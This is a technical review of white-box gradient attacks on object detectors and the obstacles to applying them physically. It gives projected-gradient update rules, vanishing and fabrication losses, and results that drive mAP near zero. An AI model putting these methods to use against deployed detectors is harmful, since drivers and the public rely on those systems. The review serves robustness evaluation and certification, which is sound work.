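# White-box gradient attacks on object detectors and the difficulty of carrying them into the physical world

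## What object detectors do and what a white-box gradient attack requires

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots depend on detectors. In a white-box gradient attack, an attacker with a full copy of the model uses its gradients to compute a change to one image. The change is too faint for most people to notice, but it makes the detector miss objects, misplace them or report objects that are not there. The attack works very well on image files, but nobody has shown it working in the same form on real objects in front of a camera. For physical attacks, researchers have instead used gradients to design a single conspicuous pattern in advance for many views, and then printed it.

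### From pixels to boxes

A detector receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A neural network condenses this grid into a coarser one whose entries describe edges, textures and parts of objects, and its last layers turn those features into candidate boxes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes each candidate as having four coordinates, an objectness score between 0 and 1 for the chance that the box holds any object, and a list of class probabilities. The confidence score is the objectness times the probability of the most likely class, so a box with objectness 0.9 and a "car" probability of 0.8 has confidence 0.72. Some detectors compute no separate objectness score and use the class score for both purposes, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024)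 note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*.

One image can yield thousands of candidate boxes, many of them on the same car. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one of them shifted sideways by a single pixel, share 90 pixels out of 110, an IoU of 0.82. Non-maximum suppression uses IoU to remove duplicates. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, it sorts the boxes by score, keeps the highest, deletes every box that overlaps it too much (an IoU above 0.7, say) and repeats with what remains. A final filter drops boxes with low scores. This procedure makes an object harder to hide, because if an attacker lowers the score of only the best box on a car, the next best survives in its place. The attacker has to lower the score of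 every candidate box on the car.

Detectors differ in how they produce candidate boxes. In a two-stage detector, one part of the network proposes regions and another classifies them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses a small network to score nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each position of the feature grid, which gives about 21,600 anchors per image over roughly 2,400 positions. The best 300 or so go on to the second stage, which names the object and adjusts the box. One-stage detectors such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once") and SSD skip the proposals and predict boxes, a class and a confidence for each grid cell in a single pass. They are faster, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes their old disadvantage in accuracy as much reduced.

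Transformer detectors also do without non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate detections. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the type with a model named DETR, which has a fixed number of output slots, many more than a typical image has objects. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, and every unpaired slot should output "no object". Two slots that report the same car therefore incur a penalty, so the model learns to avoid most duplicates. The slots coordinate through self-attention, a kind of layer in which each element combines information from all the others using computed weights. According to *DS-Det* (2025), doing without non-maximum suppression also avoids a known fault of that step, which can delete a real object partly hidden behind another.

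The boundaries between detector types have since blurred. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-stage detector that borrows one-to-one training and by default returns at most 300 boxes with no suppression step. A detector's design matters to an attacker, who has to target some quantity inside the model. Older attacks targeted proposals, anchors or objectness, but *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) observes that a detection transformer has no dense map of objectness to target.

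### Mean average precision

Researchers grade detectors, and attacks on them, by mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with a real object passes a threshold, often 0.5. Suppose a test set contains two cars and the detector returns three "car" boxes, one with confidence 0.9 on a car, one with 0.8 on a shadow, and one with 0.6 on the other car. When the boxes are counted in order of confidence, precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) is 1, then 1/2, then 2/3, and recall (the share of real cars found so far) is 1/2, then 1/2, then 1. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, using at each level of recall the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. In this example, that precision is 1 for recall up to 1/2 and 2/3 for recall from 1/2 to 1, so the average precision is 0.83.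 The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes. If the only other class were "person" and it scored 0.50, the mAP would be 0.67.

If an attack removes the box with confidence 0.9, the shadow moves to the top of the list, one real car goes undetected, and average precision for cars drops to 0.25. If the attack instead leaves all three boxes alone and adds two phantom cars with confidence 0.95, average precision falls to 0.40, even though both real cars are still on the list. A low mAP under attack therefore does not show whether objects vanished or phantoms appeared, a difference that matters a good deal for a self-driving car's braking decisions.

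Most of the figures in this field come from COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes. Its score averages results over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and papers usually report it on a scale of 0 to 100. The score is strict enough that a detector scoring in the forties is still usable, and the YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5. Nguyen and colleagues use "mAP" only for an average over thresholds, while other authors also use it for the score at a single threshold. Figures from different benchmarks are not comparable.

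### One step of the attack

Training a detector involves computing a loss, a number that grows with the errors in the output, and then the gradient of that loss with respect to the model's parameters, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. The attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input image. For a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, one backward pass through the network yields 921,600 numbers, one for each colour value, showing how the loss would change if that value rose slightly.

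Projected gradient descent, which Jayasundara and colleagues credit to Madry and colleagues (2018), turns this gradient into a perturbation δ by repeating one step:

δ(new) = clip( δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε )

Here g is the gradient at the current perturbed image, α is the step size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in g, so every colour value moves up or down by the same amount, α. Clipping (the "projection") brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it, and a second clip keeps the image's values between 0 and 1. To lower a loss, an attacker replaces the plus sign with a minus sign.

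A common setting is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, with α = 2/255 and ten steps. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this ε allows a value of 128 to end up anywhere between 120 and 136. Starting from zero perturbation, four steps in the same direction would reach the limit. The remaining steps revise the values whose gradient has changed sign along the way.

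The damage a small perturbation does depends almost entirely on how its changes are arranged across the image. To a first approximation, the loss changes by the sum of g·δ over all colour values. If each δ equals ε times the sign of its g, every term is positive and the terms add up. Random noise of the same strength produces terms of both signs, which largely cancel. With n entries of equal size, the aligned sum is about √n times the typical random one, or 960 times for the image above. The approximation holds only close to the current image, so the attacker takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Jayasundara and colleagues found the expected kind of difference on DETR, which scored 42.1 mAP on clean images. Random noise within the 8/255 budget lowered the score to 39.9, while their optimised perturbation lowered it to 0.97.

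The attacker can choose the loss. A loss that lowers objectness makes the detector miss objects, and one that raises it makes the detector report objects that aren't there. Other losses shift the box coordinates or favour a wrong label. The loss in *Corrupting Attention* disrupts the transformer's self-attention weights, which makes detection fail, and it doesn't use boxes or labels.

### Three requirements that come apart

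An attack of this kind requires access to the model's gradients, a new optimisation for each image, and the ability to change any pixel. The term "white-box" properly refers only to the access, though discussions of real-world danger often use it for all three. Nguyen and colleagues classify attacks on each requirement separately, and their survey includes attacks that meet only some of them. G-UAP computes one whole-frame perturbation for use on every image, while RPAttack optimises for each image separately but changes only patches.

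Whether an attacker has access to a detector's gradients depends on what they know about the model. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, defined a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the trained network, and a black-box attacker as one who, like an ordinary user, has only its outputs. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds the practical condition that the attacker must also be able to reproduce the steps that prepare an image for the model. When the weights are public, as they are for YOLO26, an attacker can get access by downloading them. The attacker needs this access only while designing the pattern. The finished pattern is an arrangement of colours, so someone can print it and carry it into the street without knowing that the model exists.

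An attacker cannot run the per-image optimisation in advance, because the perturbation depends on a frame that does not exist until the camera captures it. With a live camera, the computation must also keep up with the frame rate. The AFOG attack in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) takes between 1.45 and 54 seconds per image, depending on the detector, whereas traffic monitoring requires at least ten frames per second. Some published methods take 0.05 seconds or less, so speed is not the decisive obstacle. But even an instantaneous computation would come too late for an attacker who can change only the scene, because they would need to know the frame before the camera captured it.

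The attack also requires control over every pixel at the moment of capture. The budget ε limits the size of each change but not its location, and AFOG altered about 97% of the pixels, including the background. A person with a sticker controls perhaps one pixel in fifty. By the first-order sum above, if all pixels counted equally, each change on the sticker would have to be fifty times as large to have the same effect. Fifty times 0.031 is about 1.6, which exceeds the full range from black to white. Pixels on the object probably count for more than the average pixel, so the required change should be smaller, but the estimate gives some idea of why physical patterns are so conspicuous.

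An attacker who breaks into the link between camera and computer could meet all three requirements on live video. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists an attack of this type, HitM, which intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. The paper correctly classes HitM as digital, because the attacker edits the data after the camera captures it. A physical attack changes the scene, the light or the optics, and reaches the model only through the camera.

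### The question

Researchers have tested white-box attacks on detectors in the physical world since about 2018 by printing and filming gradient-designed patterns. The survey by Li and colleagues lists five white-box physical attacks on object detectors from 2018 to 2026, including ShapeShifter in 2018. Li and colleagues classify the patch that Thys and colleagues designed in 2019 to hide people from a detector as a digital attack, but Nguyen and colleagues classify it as both digital and physical.

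The faint, whole-frame perturbation made for one image has not been carried into the physical world. The question is whether an attacker who can change only the scene, the light or the optics can make a real camera deliver such a perturbation to the detector. It would have to be tailored to the frame in which it appears, spread across that frame, stay within a budget of about 8/255, and have an effect comparable to the one on stored images. If this can't be done, the next questions are which of these conditions fails and whether the cause is inadequate equipment or something more basic.

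Two groups need the answer, and the first is the people who test and certify detectors. Zouzou and colleagues, several of them at Airbus, want to help make certified runway detection possible. Such a system uses the detector's box to crop the image, finds the runway's corners in the crop, and estimates the aircraft's position from those corners. They list sensitivity to adversarial inputs among the concerns for such systems. A certifier has to decide whether a drop from 42.1 to 0.97 on stored files counts against a camera that no attacker can reach electronically.

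The other group includes manufacturers, insurers, regulators and anyone else who must estimate how likely a pattern on a wall or a jacket is to cause harm. They can overestimate the risk by assuming that results on stored images will hold in the street, or underestimate it by dismissing every gradient attack because faint perturbations are lost in printing. Direct evidence is scarce because real-world trials are what Nguyen and colleagues call "exceptionally costly". The survey cites a cheaper substitute, a study by Hingun and colleagues that simulated stickers on road signs, but notes that the study did not check how closely its simulated images match real ones.

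## Experiments on stored images: how per-image attacks work and what they achieve

Attacks on stored images take little computation, and researchers have run them on most kinds of detector. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) dates the first attacks on modern detectors to 2017 and notes that they made faint changes to an image; work on visible patches followed. In a typical experiment, a researcher uses the detector's gradients to perturb each test image in a benchmark such as COCO, runs the same detector on the altered images, and compares mAP before and after. The score usually falls close to zero. The methods differ mainly in which of the detector's outputs the loss acts on, and this choice often matters more than the refinements they are named for.

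### Attacking every proposal

An image classifier assigns one label per image, whereas Faster R-CNN classifies about 300 proposed regions, so an attacker must change many labels instead of one. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) treated each region as a separate classification problem and attacked them all together. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), assigns false labels by shuffling the class names, so every dog in an image might be labeled a boat. The loss for each region is the score of its true class minus the score of its false class, and DAG lowers the total loss across regions.

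At each step, DAG checks which regions the detector still labels correctly and adds up the gradients for those regions only. It scales the sum so that the largest change to any colour value is half a level on the scale from 0 to 255, adds it to the image and repeats. As more regions become mislabelled, later steps take less computation and focus on the remaining ones. The loop ends when no correctly labelled region remains, or after 150 steps. Unlike projected gradient descent, DAG keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and sets no overall limit ε on the perturbation. Its perturbations stay faint largely because it stops early, after 41 to 47 steps on average for the two detectors whose convergence Xie and colleagues plotted.

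Changing the image can also lead the first stage of the detector to propose different regions, which the second stage may label correctly. To deal with this, Xie and colleagues raised the overlap threshold for non-maximum suppression in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90, which left about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300. They attacked the proposals that overlapped a real object and gave its class some confidence. Almost any new region then lies within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked. Attacking denser sets of proposals lowered mAP further.

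On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes, DAG lowered one version of Faster R-CNN from 69.14 mAP to 5.92, and a version trained on more data from 72.07 to 3.36. On fewer than 1% of images, the attack had still not succeeded after 150 steps. Xie and colleagues then shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation and added it to the image again. The first detector scored 68.68, almost its clean score. This control is stricter than random noise because the shuffled perturbation contains the same values as the original in a different arrangement. The detectors of 2017 are obsolete, but later experiments have reproduced this result on newer ones.

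### Objectness: making objects vanish or appear

One-stage detectors have no proposal stage for DAG to attack. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked two of these detectors, YOLOv3 and SSD, with a method called targeted adversarial objectness gradient. It reverses the training procedure by adjusting the image, rather than the detector's weights, until the output matches a false set of labels. The attack uses projected gradient descent with ε = 0.031 and ten steps of size 0.008.

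In the vanishing mode, the false label lists no objects. YOLOv3's training loss has terms for the objectness, position and class of boxes that should contain an object, and one term that penalises objectness in all other boxes. With an empty label, only that last term remains. Each step of the attack then lowers the objectness of all candidate boxes at once, so no second-best box is left to replace the best one.

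The fabrication mode uses the detector's output on the clean image as the label and raises the loss instead of lowering it. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), which covers the same family of attacks, derives both modes from the gradient of the objectness loss. Most candidate boxes lie on background, so presumably the easiest way to raise this loss is to make the detector report objects in many of them. A third mode leaves the boxes in place and changes their labels. In one photograph of a person on a bicycle, TOG targeted each object's second most likely class, and the detector reported a dog on a horse. When TOG targeted the least likely class, the detector reported two buses, each with at least 95% confidence.

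On PASCAL VOC, the vanishing attack lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43 to 0.31, and the fabrication attack lowered it to 1.41. The two scores are nearly the same, although the first attack removes detections and the second adds false ones. SSD512, a version of SSD for larger images, held up slightly better, with its mAP falling from 79.83 to 9.90 under the vanishing attack and 8.34 under the fabrication attack.

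Chow and colleagues also trained a universal perturbation, a single faint overlay for every image, with the same budget as the per-image attack. Optimising for each image separately lowered YOLOv3 to 0.31 mAP, compared with 14.16 for the universal overlay, and SSD512 to 9.90, compared with 46.17. The overlay was much faster to use. For a smaller version of YOLOv3, training it took eight hours, but applying it took 0.00136 seconds per image, compared with 0.37 seconds for the per-image attack. The universal attack is white-box by the usual definition, because training the overlay uses the target's gradients. Chow and colleagues call it black-box because the attacker needs no access to the model when applying the overlay.

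It is less clear why objectness makes such a good target. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked the objectness, position and class losses of YOLOv4 separately. By their measure, the objectness attack was more effective than the alternatives by about 45% on the driving dataset KITTI and 44% on a traffic subset of COCO. Their explanation rests on a two-dimensional map of many attacked versions of one image, in which the class attacks and the position attacks form separate groups and the objectness attacks lie between them. This is thin evidence, since such maps distort distances and this one covers a single image. A simpler explanation is that YOLO detectors multiply objectness into the confidence of every box, so a change in objectness affects a box whatever its class. Choi and Tian also retrained the detector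 on attacked images, including objectness attacks, and recovered up to 21 points of mAP on KITTI and 12 on the COCO subset.

### Attacks that do not depend on the detector's design

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, objected that DAG needs region proposals and that TOG needs either proposals or anchors, which several newer detectors lack. Their method, LGP, works on the raw output boxes that any detector produces. On the clean image it selects a fixed number of good boxes for each real object, so that an object with hundreds of boxes does not outweigh one with only a few. After each step it finds the boxes in the new output that best match the selected ones, because a slightly shifted neighbour often replaces a suppressed box. It then attacks the shape, position and class of these boxes together, with a penalty that discourages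 changes to the background. LGP worked on sixteen detectors. It needs no human labels, and against one detector it did better without them, reducing mAP to 2.1 when it used the detector's own predictions on the clean image as the reference and to 5.9 when it used the true labels.

Attackers can also look for the smallest harmful change to an image, instead of the most harmful change of a given size. An attack by Carlini and Wagner does this for classifiers by minimising the sum of the perturbation's squared size and a penalty that applies while the label is still correct. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, adapted this attack and two other standard attacks on classifiers to DETR. DETR refines its predictions in a series of decoder layers, and Nazeri and colleagues strengthened the Carlini and Wagner attack by adding losses from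 the intermediate layers to the loss from the last one. They found DETR about as vulnerable as convolutional detectors.

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, confined the perturbation to the detected boxes and let the attacker stop at a chosen level of distortion. On COCO, they lowered the mAP of YOLOv8x, the largest version of YOLOv8, from 40.02 to 0.05, and that of Faster R-CNN from 27.90 to 0.10. The larger versions of YOLOv8 needed more steps and more distortion than the small ones. About 120 steps were usually enough, but one image in which an orange's box lay inside a person's box took 580.

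### AFOG, step by step

AFOG, the attack by Yahn and colleagues, works on transformers and on convolutional detectors. It first runs the detector on the clean image and records the boxes and labels, which then serve as the correct answers. Next it creates two grids of the same size as the image. The perturbation map P starts with random values between −ε and ε. The attention map A starts with a 1 in every position and sets how strongly P applies at each pixel. This map belongs to the attack and is separate from the self-attention inside the detector. The attacked image is

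x(adv) = Π( x + A ⊙ P )

where ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry and Π, the projection, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. Suppose that P is 0.016 at some pixel and that A has grown to 1.5 there. The change is then 0.024, which is within the budget of 0.031. If P is already 0.031, the product is 0.047 and the projection cuts it to 0.031. So the attention map can strengthen weak entries and fade out unhelpful ones, but it cannot exceed the budget.

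The detector then processes the attacked image. AFOG computes a box loss and a class loss by comparing the new output with the recorded one, then takes the gradient of their sum with respect to both maps. For P, it keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, as projected gradient descent does. For A, it normalises the gradient, which preserves the relative sizes of the entries. AFOG then updates both maps by one step, and the cycle repeats ten times.

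The paper's equations add the gradient term to each map in that step, but its pseudocode subtracts it. Adding fits the stated aim, because the loss is supposed to grow as the attacked output moves away from the clean one. Following the pseudocode literally would pull the output back towards the correct answer. The results show that Yahn and colleagues ran the attack in the harmful direction, but anyone who rebuilds AFOG from the paper must first work out which sign is correct.

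AFOG has two variants that correspond to TOG's modes. AFOG-V replaces the recorded detections with an empty set, which pushes the detector towards outputting no boxes. AFOG-F keeps even the low-confidence boxes that a detector would normally discard, sets their scores to 1 and pushes the detector towards outputting all of them.

### What AFOG achieved

Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve transformer detectors on 5,000 COCO images, using ε = 0.031 and ten steps. The basic attack lowered the mAP of DETR-R50, a small detector, from 42.1 to 4.1, and that of the larger Swin-L from 56.8 to 7.3. The table gives the results for five of the twelve detectors.

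| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG-V (vanishing) | AFOG-F (fabrication) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

DETA keeps 25.6 mAP under the basic attack but only 3.7 under the vanishing variant, which has the same budget and number of steps. The vanishing variant was stronger on eleven of the twelve detectors, the exception being DETR-R50. The choice of loss therefore strongly affects any single result, and a detector that looks fairly robust under one attack may fail under another.

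The paper's largest reported reduction, by a factor of 37.8, comes from the fabrication variant on AlignDETR; the basic attack never exceeded a factor of about 15. The claimed improvement of up to 83% over earlier attacks is for Swin-L and compares AFOG with a method that computed its perturbations on a different model, which is a much harder task. AFOG's learned attention map improved the results by 15.1% on average and by at most 30.6%, on InternImage. AFOG left that detector with 7.3 mAP. If the percentage is relative to the version without the map, that version would have left about 10.5 mAP, so plain projected gradient descent would account for most of the drop in mAP.

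AFOG and TOG perform similarly on older convolutional detectors. TOG reduces YOLOv3 from 83.43 mAP to 0.56, while AFOG reduces it to 2.28 according to the paper's table and 2.62 according to its text. AFOG is stronger on SSD300, leaving 0.50 mAP compared with TOG's 0.86, and slightly stronger on Faster R-CNN. These scores after the attacks are all below 3, so the ranking has little practical meaning.

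The time per image depends mostly on the size of the detector. On an A100 data-centre GPU, ten steps took 1.45 seconds for DETR-R50, 7.13 for Swin-L and 54.34 for EVA, which has over a billion parameters. The vanishing variant took 0.99 seconds on DETR-R50.

AFOG changed about 97% of the pixels in an image, by an average of 0.017, or a little over four levels out of 255. Coverage is this high partly because the sign function moves every pixel whose gradient is not exactly zero, however little that pixel matters. DAG keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, and in the comparison by Yahn and colleagues it changed only 49% of the pixels while reducing Faster R-CNN to 3.56 mAP. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) worked without gradients and restricted an existing attack to the pixels that a detection depends on, which cut the share of changed pixels from 98.7%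 to 7.2% at a similar success rate.

Yahn and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible, but their evidence is numerical measures and sample images, not tests with human viewers. The measures also conflict on YOLOv3, where AFOG's perturbation is smaller than TOG's by Euclidean distance (0.013 against 0.083), but TOG's images are closer to the originals by structural similarity (0.875 against 0.801, where 1 means identical).

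When AFOG does not succeed within ten steps, it is most often because the detector still finds the main subject. In one failed example, the attention map put much of its weight on a distant person at the edge of the image. The detector reported many phantom objects there but still found the main subject. In another, the map missed a fire hydrant altogether, and the detector still found it. In both cases, the detector's self-attention still linked the parts of the object to one another, whereas these links broke down in successful attacks.

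### Per-image attacks in 2026

Jayasundara and colleagues made this breakdown the goal of their attack. For each position inside a detected box, the attack pushes the detector's self-attention weights towards a fixed corrupted target. One target, dispersion, makes all the weights equal, so that every part of every object receives the same average of the whole image. Another, re-ranking, reverses their order, so that each position gives the most weight to what it should ignore. A third shuffles the weights, and a fourth moves the peak to the least relevant position. All four reduced DETR-R50 to below 3 mAP, with dispersion reducing it furthest, to 0.97. With a quarter of the budget or half the steps, the attack still outperformed the basic AFOG at full strength.

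Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attention attack only with the basic version of AFOG. They used dispersion against all eight detectors, which left Swin-L with 4.73 mAP and EVA with 11.56. AFOG-V, which uses the older vanishing loss, had already reached 2.4 and 4.1 on these two detectors with the same budget and number of steps. Re-ranking lowered Swin-L to 1.44, so the attention attack does have the lowest figure for that detector, but AFOG-V's is still much lower for EVA. Published claims of a new record in this field often depend on which variant of the previous method was chosen for comparison.

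Other papers use per-image attacks as tests. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applies projected gradient descent to EMS-YOLO, a detector built from spiking neurons, which exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies a defence and tests it against an attacker who knows the model's architecture and weights and uses projected gradient descent to remove or insert boxes.

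### One overlay for many frames

A per-image attack computes a new perturbation for every image, so it never has to cope with a change of scene. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested how much variation a single faint overlay can withstand. Their paper, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, uses the TOG framework to train a universal vanishing overlay against YOLOv3, so its results do not measure per-image attacks. The videos show nine vehicles, from a pickup truck to a battle tank, driving in circles at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. They were filmed in visible light by day and in infrared by day and night.

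The team first varied the budget ε on the daytime infrared videos. Without an overlay, the detector scored 0.59 mAP on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell to 0.39 with an overlay at ε = 4/255, to 0.16 at 6/255 and to 0.03 at 8/255. The overlay became easier to see from 9/255 upwards, so the team settled on 8/255. They judged visibility themselves and note that a trained operator might still notice the overlay.

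An overlay trained only on vehicles at 1,500 metres lowered the detector's average score at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. With a shuffled copy of the overlay the average was 0.46, and with random noise it stayed at 0.55. The abstract reports a median reduction of more than 95% across distances, but the median of the figures in the paper's table is about 90%. In a second test, the team trained an overlay on an infantry fighting vehicle and an SUV, then applied it to the other seven vehicles. The average reduction was 97% for infrared by day, 87% for infrared by night and 75% for visible light. In visible light, the score for one armoured personnel carrier fell by just over half.

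These results show that a faint overlay can remain effective despite large changes in the object, but they do not test changes in the overlay itself. The program added the overlay to each frame at full strength and in the same alignment with the pixel grid, whether the vehicle was near or far. A pattern painted on the vehicle would have shrunk, turned and moved along with it.

The overlays did much worse when van Lier and colleagues switched sensors. The one trained on daytime infrared reduced the score by 39% on night infrared and by 29% on visible light, and the one trained on visible light reduced it by only 7% and 2% on the two infrared sets. The team had trained a separate detector for each of the three sets, so switching sets changed the model's parameters as well as the images, and the effect of the camera can't be separated from the effect of the detector.

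### No camera between attacker and detector

A per-image experiment tests how badly a given model's output can go wrong when no pixel of a stored image changes by more than ε. A low score proves that harmful changes of that size exist, but a high score doesn't rule them out, as DETA's 25.6 illustrates, because an attack with a different loss may find changes that the first one missed. The method is useful for comparing detectors or testing a defence if the tester tries several strong attacks. The altered pixel values go straight from the attacker's program to the detector, so these experiments don't test the effects of printing, lighting or cameras.

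Some researchers acknowledge this limit. *Fluently Lying* leaves physical evaluation to future work, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that attacks which succeed digitally weaken in the physical world because of changes in viewpoint, lighting and printing. Pham and colleagues call their method suitable for real-world applications but did not test it in one. Their example uses surveillance camera frames that they altered after recording. Nazeri and colleagues regard digital patches as less practical for real-world use than pixel-level changes, because patches are easier to see and their effect depends on where they are placed. This may be true for an attacker who can edit the image file, but a patch can at least be made as a physical object when the attacker can't.

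Van Lier and colleagues are the most specific about what an attacker would need. The attacker needs full access to the model to design the overlay, and access to the camera hardware or its output stream to use it, for example during maintenance or through a software update. They also note that the overlay adds very fine detail that a camera's optics might not normally let through, and suggest that defenders could look for such detail as a sign of tampering. If a lens does filter it out, it would also filter out a faint pattern placed in the scene, but none of these experiments measured how much would survive.

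## Analysis: why a perturbation made for one image fails on a physical object

Optical blur is one of several obstacles that can stop a faint perturbation from reaching a detector. The attacker also doesn't know the frame in advance, controls only part of it, can't keep the pattern lined up with the pixel grid, and gets no gradients from a printer or a camera. Better equipment or optimisation can reduce most of these obstacles, but the pattern usually becomes more visible or is no longer specific to a single image. The main exception is timing, because the attacker has to make the pattern before the camera captures the frame.

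### Timing

AFOG takes 1.45 seconds per image against DETR-R50, which is about 43 frames of video at 30 frames a second. Against EVA it takes 54 seconds, or about 1,630 frames. Even against SSD300, a small and much older detector, Yahn and colleagues measured 0.49 seconds, or about 15 frames. A car at 50 km/h travels 20 metres in 1.45 seconds, so the view would have changed by the time the perturbation was ready.

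An attacker can close this gap with faster computation, by training a second network to produce a pattern in one pass, with no new optimisation for each image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a generator in *DynamicPAE*. It takes the attacker's own view of the scene and returns a suitable pattern in real time. They report that average precision fell by 58.8% on representative detectors, including DETR, about twice the effect of the best fixed patterns. The generator makes patterns for physical use rather than faint whole-frame overlays, but it shows that tailoring a pattern to the scene need not take seconds.

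An attacker who can change only the scene never has the finished frame to work from, however fast their computer is, and can at best predict it from earlier frames. With a parked car and a fixed camera, the prediction may be close, but it won't be exact. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras, and on average 78% of the pixels differed between successive shots.

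Timing therefore makes it impossible in principle to compute a scene change from the same frame in which it appears. The change could still be computed from a predicted frame, if the perturbation works despite small errors in the prediction.

### Area

AFOG changes nearly every pixel, and the areas it emphasizes are not always on objects. In a photograph of a boat, its attention map gave weight to the sky, which a physical attacker can't alter. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) lists changes to the background among the problems with applying digital methods in physical space.

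The surface an attacker controls may fill only a tiny part of the image. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs seen from the air. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, a decal 2 metres square covers about 36 by 36 pixels, or 0.14% of their 1280 by 720 frame.

The part of a perturbation that falls on the object has more effect than its share of the pixels suggests, however. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, computed perturbations for whole photographs, then applied only the part inside the object's box or only the part outside it. The inside part alone lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, about as much as the full perturbation did. With only the outside part, accuracy stayed roughly 40 percentage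 points higher. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, found a similar effect with Faster R-CNN. A faint change confined to the stop sign in a single image made the detector detect a vase instead. Hiding a face took a slightly larger change when it was confined to the face than when it covered the whole image.

So a physical attacker controls only part of the image, and how much this matters depends on the aim. Someone who wants to hide the object that carries the pattern already controls the most influential pixels. Hiding every object in the frame, as AFOG-V does, would probably require changing the lighting, the lens or a large part of the scene, which is difficult but possible in principle.

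### Amplitude

A change of at most 8/255 can be obscured by print error, sensor noise and compression. Shrestha and colleagues measured print error by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it and comparing the scanned colours with the ones they had requested. They used ΔE00, a standard scale of perceived colour difference on which 1 is roughly the smallest difference people notice. The median error was 14.4, and one colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9. The average chroma, a measure of how vivid a colour is, fell by 46%. Brightening a mid-grey by the full 8/255 produces a difference of about 3 on the same scale, so the median print error was nearly five times as large.

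Printing is less destructive than the comparison suggests, because much of the error is repeatable. An attacker can measure it and design with colours the printer can produce. When Shrestha and colleagues did this, the attack's success rose against three of six segmentation models (which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes) and fell against two of four detectors. Their decals were plainly visible, though, and a faint perturbation is more easily lost in printing because a printer may render two colours a few levels apart as the same colour.

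Sensor noise is also less of an obstacle than its peak values suggest. When Biton and colleagues photographed a static scene, the largest difference between successive shots averaged 75 levels, over nine times the budget, but that figure counts only the value that changed most in each pair of images. If the frames were 1920 by 1080 pixels, the average Euclidean distance they report would mean a typical change of about three levels. Such noise doesn't simply erase a perturbation, because its effects on the loss mostly cancel out while the perturbation's effects still add up. Noise weakens an attack when the attack relies on details of the network's response that hold only very close to the original image.

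Iterative attacks appear to rely on such details. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed perturbed images, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs to an image classifier. Software used codes in the corners of each sheet to crop each image and warp it back to its original shape. The image filled the classifier's whole view and the software restored most of the alignment, so the experiment nearly isolates the effects of printing and photography. The table gives the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stopped working after the images were photographed.

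| Budget ε | One gradient step | Iterative | Iterative, aimed at the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8/255 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4/255 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
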